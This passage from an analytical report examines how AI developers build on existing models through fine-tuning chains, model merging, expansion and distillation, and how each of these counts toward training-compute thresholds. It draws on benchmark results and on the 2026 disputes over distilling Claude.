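| SWE-1.7 (Jul 2026) | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| SWE-2 (Sep 2026) | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-2 Flash (Nov 2026) | Inkling-Small | FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 |

Moonshot had already applied a lot of reinforcement learning to both Kimi models, so Pan and colleagues regard the gain on K2.7 as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which more training of this kind stops helping. The gain on K3 was about half as large, but Cognition had not reached a ceiling with SWE-2. After Cognition trained K3 again, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for SWE-2, and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 24.2%.

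The same round of training improved the model's hacking. Its score on ExploitGym, where models have to exploit software vulnerabilities, rose from 12.1% to 27.3%, compared with 34.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition attributes the improvement to training aimed at general intelligence and long tasks. A company trying to build a better programming model can end up with a considerably more dangerous one, and the amount of compute used would not reveal this.

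Of these models, SWE-2 Flash comes closest to the concern that developers could reach frontier capability through many small training steps. Its base, by the American company Thinking Machines, uses only 12 billion parameters per token. Pre-training such a model would take about 139 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the base very likely used far less compute than that. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning, after which the model matched SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0 with a tenth of the parameters. It also beat OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna on that test, 24.0% to 21.9%. On DeepSWE 1.1, another coding test, it remained well behind SWE-2 (60.1% to 73.0%).

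### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hobbyists and small companies make most derivatives of open models and share them on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models there and rebuilt their family trees from the models' descriptions, where uploaders can name the model theirs came from. The trees varied widely in size and structure, and many models descended from a few ancestors. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face data from March in which Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined.

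A model on Hugging Face can be several generations from its ancestor with almost no added training compute, because the site also lists compressed copies and merged models as descendants.

Laufer and colleagues compared licenses, languages and documentation across generations of models. Models resembled their relatives, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child, because people changed models quickly and in similar directions. Descendants of models that supported many languages tended to support only English, which looks like specialization. Documentation got shorter and more often came from a template. Licenses became more permissive, often in breach of the parent's terms. These comparisons don't show whether later generations are more capable, which would require running the same tests on parent and child, as in Cognition's tables.

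Trees like these include only the parents that people choose to name. When an uploader leaves the field empty, a derivative looks like an original model, and Horwitz and colleagues (2025) write in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that most public models have no useful documentation. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents a way to recover some of the missing links. A fine-tuned model's parameters stay numerically close to its parent's, so an investigator can often work out which models are related by comparing their parameters. Outsiders can't do this for Composer, because Cursor offers it only through its own products. They learned about Kimi from stray references to its name.

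### Why old models lose their value

Matthew Barnett made the main case against long chains in *The Limited Benefit of Recycling Foundation Models* (2023), written for the research group Epoch AI. Reusing an old model saves the compute used to train it. But when frontier compute grows fast, that saving soon becomes a small share of the compute a new frontier model needs, so recycling can raise capabilities only modestly.

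The effect is easy to work out. Suppose frontier compute grows by a factor g each year, and take g = 4.5, the middle of the four- to fivefold growth that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, also of Epoch AI, estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024). A frontier model from a year ago then supplies 1/4.5, or 22%, of the compute for a new one, and a model from two years ago supplies 5%. Even a frontier developer that managed to reuse all of its past training every year would have

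1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … = g / (g − 1) = 1.29

times the compute of its latest year alone. The frontier grows by 29% in about two months.

A chain of small steps has to run against the same growth. If each step adds a fraction s to the compute accumulated so far, keeping pace takes

n = ln g / ln(1 + s)

steps a year. With steps of a third, this is ln 4.5 / ln(4/3) = 5.2, or between 4.8 and 5.6 for growth of four- to fivefold. With the more typical fine-tuning step of 1%, it is about 150. The worked chain grows from 6.0 to 11.0 units, which the frontier would do in about five months, so its five companies after A would need to finish in that time just to avoid losing ground.

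A chain that only keeps pace with the frontier also stays as far behind as it started. A chain starting from 6 × 10^24 FLOP in April 2025 would have had less than one-sixteenth of the training compute of the two largest public models. Even if the frontier had stopped advancing, the chain would have needed about ten more steps, each adding a third to its total compute, to catch up.

Cursor did keep pace for a while by taking very large steps. Within two months of K2.5's release, Composer 2 had multiplied its base's compute by about four, an increase that takes nearly a year at the frontier. By then Cursor was paying for something close to a new model. It has since announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This decision fits Barnett's argument well. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new total would be about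 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and building on Composer 2.5 could have supplied at most a tenth of it.

The argument is weaker for companies far from the frontier. Company B in the worked chain contributes 1.5 units and inherits 6.0, so the old model supplies most of its total. Barnett's argument is also about compute, and ability does not always grow in proportion to compute. DeepSeek raised its total compute by only about 27% in a year when the frontier's grew more than fourfold, and still caught up in competition mathematics.

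### New bases restart the chain

When someone releases a better base model, a company can drop its previous version and train from the new base instead. Cognition's record has two examples. Its SWE-1.6 model scored 9.4% on FrontierCode 1.1. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 30.1% before Cognition trained it further, and that training added 12 points, so most of the gain from SWE-1.6 to SWE-1.7 came with the new base. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 nine days after Cognition launched SWE-1.7. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives K3 44.2% on the same test, already above SWE-1.7's 42.0%. K3 led by much more on DeepSWE 1.1, 68.5% to 37.7%.

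A company that restarts from a new open model loses its old parameters but can keep its training software and methods, as Cognition did when it moved from SWE-1.7 to SWE-2. It can also reuse its practice tasks, which may be worth more than the parameters to a company like Cursor that has real coding sessions to draw on. But it can't easily do the next big pre-training run itself, so it depends on Moonshot, Alibaba or some other developer to pay for one and give away the resulting model.

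For now, developers of base models have reasons to release their parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. Releasing the parameters lets other companies run and improve the model on their own chips. A company that specializes such a model can lead in its specialty but trail the original developer in other work, because that developer keeps improving its models too. By late November, Moonshot's K3.1 scored 59.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, ahead of SWE-2.1's 50.0%, although SWE-2.1 scored twice as high as K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0.

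Each restart also brings more inherited compute. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens of pre-training, roughly the number Moonshot used for the original K2. K3 is therefore probably over the European threshold of 10^25 before anyone else trains it further, which would rule it out for a company that wants to stay below that threshold with all inherited compute counted. K3 is probably still under the American threshold of 10^26, which would have taken about 160 trillion tokens to reach.

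## Merging and enlarging existing models

Cursor and Cognition each took one open model and trained it further. Merging combines several trained models into one, and these can include specialist models from different companies. Model expansion builds a larger model from a smaller trained one.

### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two models, the merged model is

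θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each parent contributes.

Another method works with the changes that fine-tuning made. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of its base model, τ = θ_tuned − θ_base. The merged model is the base plus the scaled task vectors:

θ = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

Suppose a base model has only two parameters, and two companies fine-tune it, one for mathematics and one for Japanese.

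| Model | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Maths specialist | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Japanese specialist | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Equal average | 1.4 | 1.95 |
| Base plus both task vectors in full | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| TIES merge | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The task vectors are (0.8, 0.3) for maths and (0, −0.4) for Japanese. Averaging them halves the maths specialist's change to the first parameter, while adding them in full keeps it. With either method, the two specialists' changes to the second parameter nearly cancel out because they have opposite signs, a problem called interference. TIES, a popular merging method, discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it keeps the Japanese specialist's change to the second parameter and drops the maths specialist's.

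These sums make sense only if each parameter plays the same role in both models. The units inside a neural network have no fixed order, so two models trained from different random starting points can store the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly keep its arrangement. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, while averaging networks trained entirely separately could ruin accuracy. Some methods reorder the units in unrelated networks so that they match, but people who merge language models normally choose parents with a common base. The parents therefore usually share a lot of training compute, so it is important to count shared ancestors only once.

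### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Merging models requires choosing how much of each parent model to use, and hobbyists mostly did this by trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). To make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, they merged three open models with seven billion parameters each: Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, and WizardMath and Abel, which specialize in mathematics in English. All three are derived from Mistral 7B.

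The search adjusted each parent's weight in the merge and the share of its parameter changes to keep. Each trial built a merged model and measured its accuracy on 1,069 school maths problems translated into Japanese. An evolutionary algorithm then used the scores to propose better settings. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the best model on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese.

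| Model | Maths in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The evolved merge beat its best parent by 22 points in maths. It also beat every parent that the researchers fine-tuned on the same problems, including the best of these, WizardMath. When they repeated the experiment with two 13-billion-parameter models that scored 13.2% and 8.0%, the merge scored 31.2%.

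Most of this gain seems to come from combining skills that the parents already had. WizardMath scores 83.2% on the English test the problems came from, so its weakness was in Japanese more than in maths. The merged model still does much worse in Japanese than WizardMath does in English. But a model that can do maths in Japanese is useful, and none of the parents did it well. *Model Merging* (2026) reports similar results for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese, where merged models were 10–20% more accurate than either parent on translated maths problems.

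Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that scoring all the candidates in Sakana's search took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The whole search would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card, but its compute is less than a millionth of the European threshold. Their own method tests each candidate on far fewer problems and uses a fiftieth of the compute. Training the parent models took much more compute than the search. An ancestor of Shisa Gamma was trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Japanese, which took 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the search.

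### Whether a merge beats its parents

Maths in Japanese combines the parents' specialties, but a merged model usually does somewhat worse than a parent on that parent's own specialty. Yadav and colleagues ran the best controlled study of this, with 384 merges of Google's PaLM 2 models, which had 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of task, such as summarization and topic classification, and merged two to eight of them at a time using four methods. They then divided each merged model's score on a task by the score of the specialist for that task, so a result of 1 means the merged model matched the specialist.

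With specialists made from the raw eight-billion-parameter model, the result was 0.66 for merges of two and 0.39 for merges of eight. With specialists made from a version that could already follow instructions, the results were 0.91 and 0.86. Larger models generally lost less, and for the largest instruction-tuned models all four methods worked about equally well. Merges also did better than the base model on most tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. Merges of eight large specialists often beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task.

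A merge can therefore have the best average score without being the best at any one subject. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, merged three specialist models, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With a seven-billion-parameter base, the merged model answered 87% of questions correctly across all three subjects, while the best specialist answered 81%. On harder versions of the tasks, both scored 41%. Sending each question to the right specialist raised the score to 50%, so merging had weakened skills that the specialists still had.

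Some merges fail outright. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges, and seven fell far below the base model. One of these combined the maths and coding specialists of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths specialist | 84.4 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
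| Coding specialist | 81.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain merge | 22.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Repaired merge | 81.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Lee and colleagues measure interference at each parameter as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. For the second parameter in the example above, this is

(0.3² + 0.4²)/2 − (−0.05)² = 0.125 − 0.0025 = 0.1225,

so averaging removes 98% of the squared change. From this measure they calculated a risk score for each merge before making it, and correctly predicted whether 12 of 14 further merges would fail. Their repair method removes averaged changes that are small compared with the interference. It rescued the Qwen merge, but the result was still worse than the maths specialist at hard maths and worse than the coding specialist at coding.

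Longer specialist training can make merging harder. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) tested this on four-billion-parameter models. Simple averages scored 64.8% in maths when the specialists had trained for a quarter of the usual time, but 20.3% when they had trained for five times as long. TIES did much better, peaking at 66.7% with three times the usual training. In the worked chain, C and D train their copies of B's model far longer than in ordinary fine-tuning, so the merge that takes the chain over the European threshold could easily produce a model worse than either parent.

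### Developers that merge their own specialists

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used merging to build Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. According to *Command A* (2025), separate teams trained expert models in areas such as code, reasoning and safety, all from one instruction-following model. Cohere averaged these fine-tuned experts into a single model, trained new experts from it using people's preferences between answers, and then averaged those. The merged model performed nearly as well as the experts, and more complex merging methods gave no significant improvement over plain averaging.

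Small differences in formatting between the experts' training data could make one expert damage another in a merge, so Cohere gave each expert some data from the other fields. The best reasoning models were sometimes poor choices for merging. Testing the merges took far more compute than making them, since Cohere tracked 500 measures of performance. Cohere then trained the merged model further to fix flaws that merging had introduced.

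The Chinese company Meituan merged specialists to build a much larger model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which has 560 billion parameters and uses 27 billion per token. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects had worked poorly. Meituan therefore trained separate specialists in science and maths, in code, and in tool use, merged their task vectors, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The final model scored 90.6% on AIME 2025, between DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5. This shows that merging can be part of building a strong large model, but not how much merging added, because the score reflects every stage of training.

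Other developers combine specialists by training one model on the specialists' outputs or feedback, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) notes that merging parameters often gives worse results than the alternatives. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, found that merging several specialists worked less well than training one model on all their tasks, and that adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three did not raise the average score. Merging is most useful to people who can download the specialists but not their training data. Unlike Cohere and Meituan, they can't retrain the specialists to make them compatible.

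### Merging again and again

A long chain might involve many merges, with more training in between. Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, tested this on models that match images with text. The models learned 20 tasks one after another, or up to 100 in longer runs. Standard methods, which train each specialist from the original base and then merge them all, did worse than training one model on the tasks in order while mixing in old examples. Results depended mainly on which model each new round of training started from and which earlier models went into the merge, and much less on the averaging formula. With larger models and more compute, repeated merging improved and could beat a model trained on all the tasks at once.

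Gilestro ran a similar experiment on language models over six generations. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model each learned six skills, one per generation and in different orders. They also practiced old skills to prevent forgetting. The table gives the average accuracy on all six skills at the end.

| Rule in each generation | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if it improves the score | 0.79 |
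| Merge with the copy's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another copy | 0.27 |

The copies that always merged kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The exact cause is unclear. At first each partner had skills that the other lacked, but by the sixth generation every copy had learned all six skills, so merging had little left to add and could still do damage. Conflicting answer formats were another possible cause, since one task required "yes" or "no" and another "1" or "2", but the collapse did not shift when Gilestro moved these tasks to earlier or later generations.

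Optional merging gave an early lead, 0.68 to 0.60, which later disappeared. By the sixth generation, every merge was being rejected under this rule. A developer who tests each merge and discards the bad ones can avoid a collapse, but in this experiment merging gave no lasting advantage over ordinary training. The model was small and the skills were fairly simple, so results might differ for a chain of large models.

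### Making a trained model larger

One way to avoid interference is to keep the specialists separate inside a bigger model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a method that makes each specialist one expert in a mixture-of-experts model, averages the parts the specialists share, and trains only the router, which decides which experts handle each token. The combined model did about as well in each field as that field's specialist.

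Model expansion enlarges a model to train it further. The small model's parameters fill part of the larger one, or a formula derives the larger model's starting values from them. The larger model then learns faster than it would from random values. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of training compute, and they propose a lower threshold for expanded models. Saving a fraction s of compute is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1/(1 − s), so this range corresponds to compute-equivalent gains of 1.25 to about 4.2.

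The 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model. The savings for language models in these studies range from about 22% to 60%, mostly on older models with well under a billion parameters. In one experiment, Peihao Wang and colleagues trained a mapping that turns the parameters of a half-size model into starting values for the full-size one. Compared with training from scratch, this saved 44.7% of the compute for BERT-Base, a Google model from 2018, and 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium.

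A simpler method is to stack copies of the small model's layers on top of each other. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) used this method to build a 24-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. In this test, enlarging the small model in one step gave an average accuracy 2.4 points higher than doubling it twice with training in between.

Meituan used stacking on a much larger scale for LongCat-Flash, the model behind LongCat-Flash-Thinking. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make the 28-layer model. The evidence that stacking helped comes from a smaller test model that used six billion parameters per token. The 14-layer stage probably used less than a thousandth of the European compute threshold, so Meituan was giving a new model a head start rather than reusing an old one that had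 taken a lot of compute to train.

How much expansion helps a developer stay below a compute threshold depends on whether the small model's compute counts toward it. Suppose a company enlarges A's base model from the worked chain, which took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If that compute counts, the company has 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP left before it reaches 10^25. To match a model trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP, expansion would have to save at least 60% of the larger model's own training compute, which is the top of the range for language models. If A's compute doesn't count, any saving is enough.

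## Training on another model's answers

Distillation requires only a teacher model's outputs, whereas merging and expansion require the original models' parameters. A developer can therefore use distillation to learn from a closed model that nobody can download. In the worked chain, company E's distillation step adds 0.5 units to the total, although E's teacher took 200 units to train.

### Two kinds of distillation

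In the first kind, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the teacher gives token a the probability p(a) and the student gives it q(a), training reduces the loss

L = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The student's loss is 0.60 and would be 0.38 if it matched the teacher exactly. From this one position the student learns the right answer and also how plausible each wrong answer is.

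The second kind is fine-tuning on text written by the teacher. Training uses only the word "Canberra" and makes the student more likely to produce it. The teacher would have to answer about 50 times, on average, for "Melbourne" to appear once. Written answers therefore carry less information per token, but a developer can check them and discard the wrong ones before training.

A paid model service normally returns text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Its customers can therefore fine-tune a student model on the answers, but they can't train it to match the teacher's full probabilities. Matching is also harder if the two models split text into different tokens. A company that owns both models can use either method.

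### The models DeepSeek distilled from R1

The best-documented example of the second kind comes from DeepSeek, which reused the roughly 800,000 training examples it had made for R1, about three quarters of them in mathematics and code. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on these examples, going through the set two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

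| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
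| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model came within about seven points of R1 on AIME. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming. As with DeepSeek's own series, the gains were largest in mathematics and smaller on tasks that require knowing many facts.

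Distillation beat reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model by 26 points on AIME, 17 on LiveCodeBench and 3 on MATH-500. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, so the model had to write over five million answers to learn from, while the distilled model went through about two million that already existed. But those existing answers came from a teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a much stronger base model.

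The training took very little compute. At an average of 5,355 tokens, the examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 8.6 to 12.9 billion over two or three passes. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the lower figure gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8.6 × 10^9) = 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

and the higher one 2.5 × 10^21. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so pre-training this one took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation added less than 0.1%. E's training in the worked chain uses around 200 times as much compute as DeepSeek's distillation did, so the chain is generous about how visible such a step would be. Making the examples took DeepSeek another 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at its assumed rental price, and one set served all six students.

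### When distillation saves compute

These figures leave out the teacher's training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested how much this omission matters by comparing the first kind of distillation with ordinary pre-training, where a model learns directly from the original text. Google, NVIDIA and Apple have all used distillation during pre-training.

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the size of both models and the amount of training each received, and the student could be larger than the teacher. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time was as useful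 as a large one with the same loss.

If the student has N_S parameters and learns from D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens, the full cost is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher and train the teacher. Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on which terms are counted. The last column of the table shows the result of each choice for company E, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

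| What counts | Can distillation beat ordinary training? | E's step |
|---|---|---:|
| Training the student | Yes, up to a limit | 0.4 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | Yes, up to a limit | 0.5 |
| Training both models, with stored teacher outputs | No | 200.4 |
| Training both models and running the teacher | No | 200.5 |

The limit in the first two rows is an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond it, ordinary training does at least as well, because a student that learns only from a teacher also learns the teacher's errors. In the last two rows, training the model directly is always the better use of compute for a developer who wants a single model of a given size. Distillation can still make sense if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or training many students.

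A company that buys answers from a commercial model benefits from a teacher that somebody else has already paid to train. European Union guidance leaves the teacher's training out of the student's compute total, so distillation appears to save a lot of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this and related ways can cut compute by up to about tenfold. Busbridge and colleagues found no saving in their experiments when they counted the compute used to train the teacher.

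The experiments are only a rough guide to E's case. They measured loss on web text instead of scores on difficult tasks, and every student was trained from scratch. E starts from a model that has already gone through five training stages, and it learns only from the teacher's written answers.

### What DeepSeek-V3's reported cost left out

The dispute over DeepSeek-V3's cost is also partly about leaving out the teacher model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object that the reported cost of under $6 million omits the cost of R1, from which V3 learned to reason. They think the true cost was much greater, and they use V3 as an example of how a developer could make a capable model look cheap by moving spending into activities that a rule doesn't count.

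DeepSeek disclosed that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, but that statement doesn't mention the teacher, an internal R1 model that wrote reasoning data for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains elsewhere that DeepSeek also trained expert models in subjects such as code and mathematics to generate the final examples. The cost table has no separate line for any of these models and lists only $10,000 for all of V3's post-training.

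The distillation from R1 seems to have been valuable. DeepSeek credits it for much of V3's strength in mathematics. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while the best of the other ordinary chat models in DeepSeek's comparison scored 23.3%.

DeepSeek had not published R1's cost when Casper and colleagues wrote. It later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to $5.87 million, still under $6 million. So the published cost of the teacher doesn't support the claim that the true figure was much greater.

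The criticism deserves consideration for two reasons. First, V3's teacher was an earlier internal model, not the R1 that DeepSeek released, and its cost is unknown. The released R1 was cheap because it started from V3's base, whose pre-training is already counted. If the internal teacher started from an older base, that base's pre-training should be counted too. Second, research may have cost far more than either final run. For R1 alone, DeepSeek describes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and several abandoned methods, none of which the $294,000 covers. The reported figure for V3 is reasonable as the cost of repeating one training run but too low as the cost of developing the model.

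As with merges, including a teacher's training can lead to double counting. If V3's teacher came from V3's own base, adding the teacher's full total to V3's would count the base's pre-training twice.

### The dispute over Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

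| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Some companies did more than copy Claude's answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which can provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports that companies used Claude to write practice tasks. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

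Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, mainly from its own records of the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic concluded that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with them and supports US restrictions on selling chips to China.

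We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they contributed. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times the number of those examples. The small models distilled from R1 show that a dataset in this range can greatly improve a small model. But those models had never had long training in reasoning, while Moonshot and MiniMax already had capable models, so Claude's answers may have added less. Measuring their contribution would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without. Anthropic's account includes no such comparison, and an outsider without the training data couldn't make one.

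This training probably took very little compute. If Moonshot's exchanges were as long on average as DeepSeek's training examples, they totaled about 18 billion tokens. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on them once would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the estimated training compute for Kimi K2.5. If any of Claude's abilities did reach K2.5 this way, Composer inherited them, because Cursor built it on K2.5. Comparing parameters would not reveal the link to Claude, because a student model's parameters don't have to resemble its teacher's.

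The accusations continued after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, when US officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the claims lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The research center CSET, which published a translation titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, calls the reply the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about K3. The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak if a company can switch to a new teacher within a day, as MiniMax reportedly did. The ministry added that some Chinese models lead the world in some areas, which would be harder to explain by copying alone.

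*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Some months earlier, the US government had considered putting DeepSeek on its export blacklist, the Entity List. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the stated grounds were military and intelligence links, not distillation, and that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

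*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had still not blacklisted any developer of Chinese open models over distillation. The American response was mainly technical defenses by companies, bans on government purchases, and support for American open models. Anthropic, for example, made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

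New chip restrictions followed in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. Moonshot evidently still needs a lot of compute of its own, whatever it gets from other companies' models.

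### Whether repeated rounds add up

A long chain could include several rounds of distillation, with each student becoming the next teacher. This would raise capability only if students could surpass their teachers. Some students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments did reach a lower loss than their teachers. But the paper's formula assumes that a student with unlimited size and data would be exactly as good as its teacher, because it would copy the teacher's errors too. On that assumption, copying alone can't keep improving a model.

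As a teacher model improves, its probabilities become harder for a weak student to imitate, and beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and found that it depends on how well the teacher and student can each learn, not just on their sizes. A small model near the end of a chain may therefore gain little from a frontier teacher.

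Discarding wrong answers changes this, because the student then learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average. While building R1, DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of V3's base model on an intermediate model's correct solutions and other data. The intermediate model had the same base, so this is close to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

| Test | Model that wrote the solutions | Fresh copy trained on the filtered data |
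|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese academic subjects) | 91.9 | 86.4 |

On the AIME mathematics exam, the student solved about one more problem than its teacher, but it scored lower on both tests of knowledge. The large gain in code editing probably came from other data, since DeepSeek had added software engineering examples. Filtering has the same limit as reinforcement learning, because if the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to keep.

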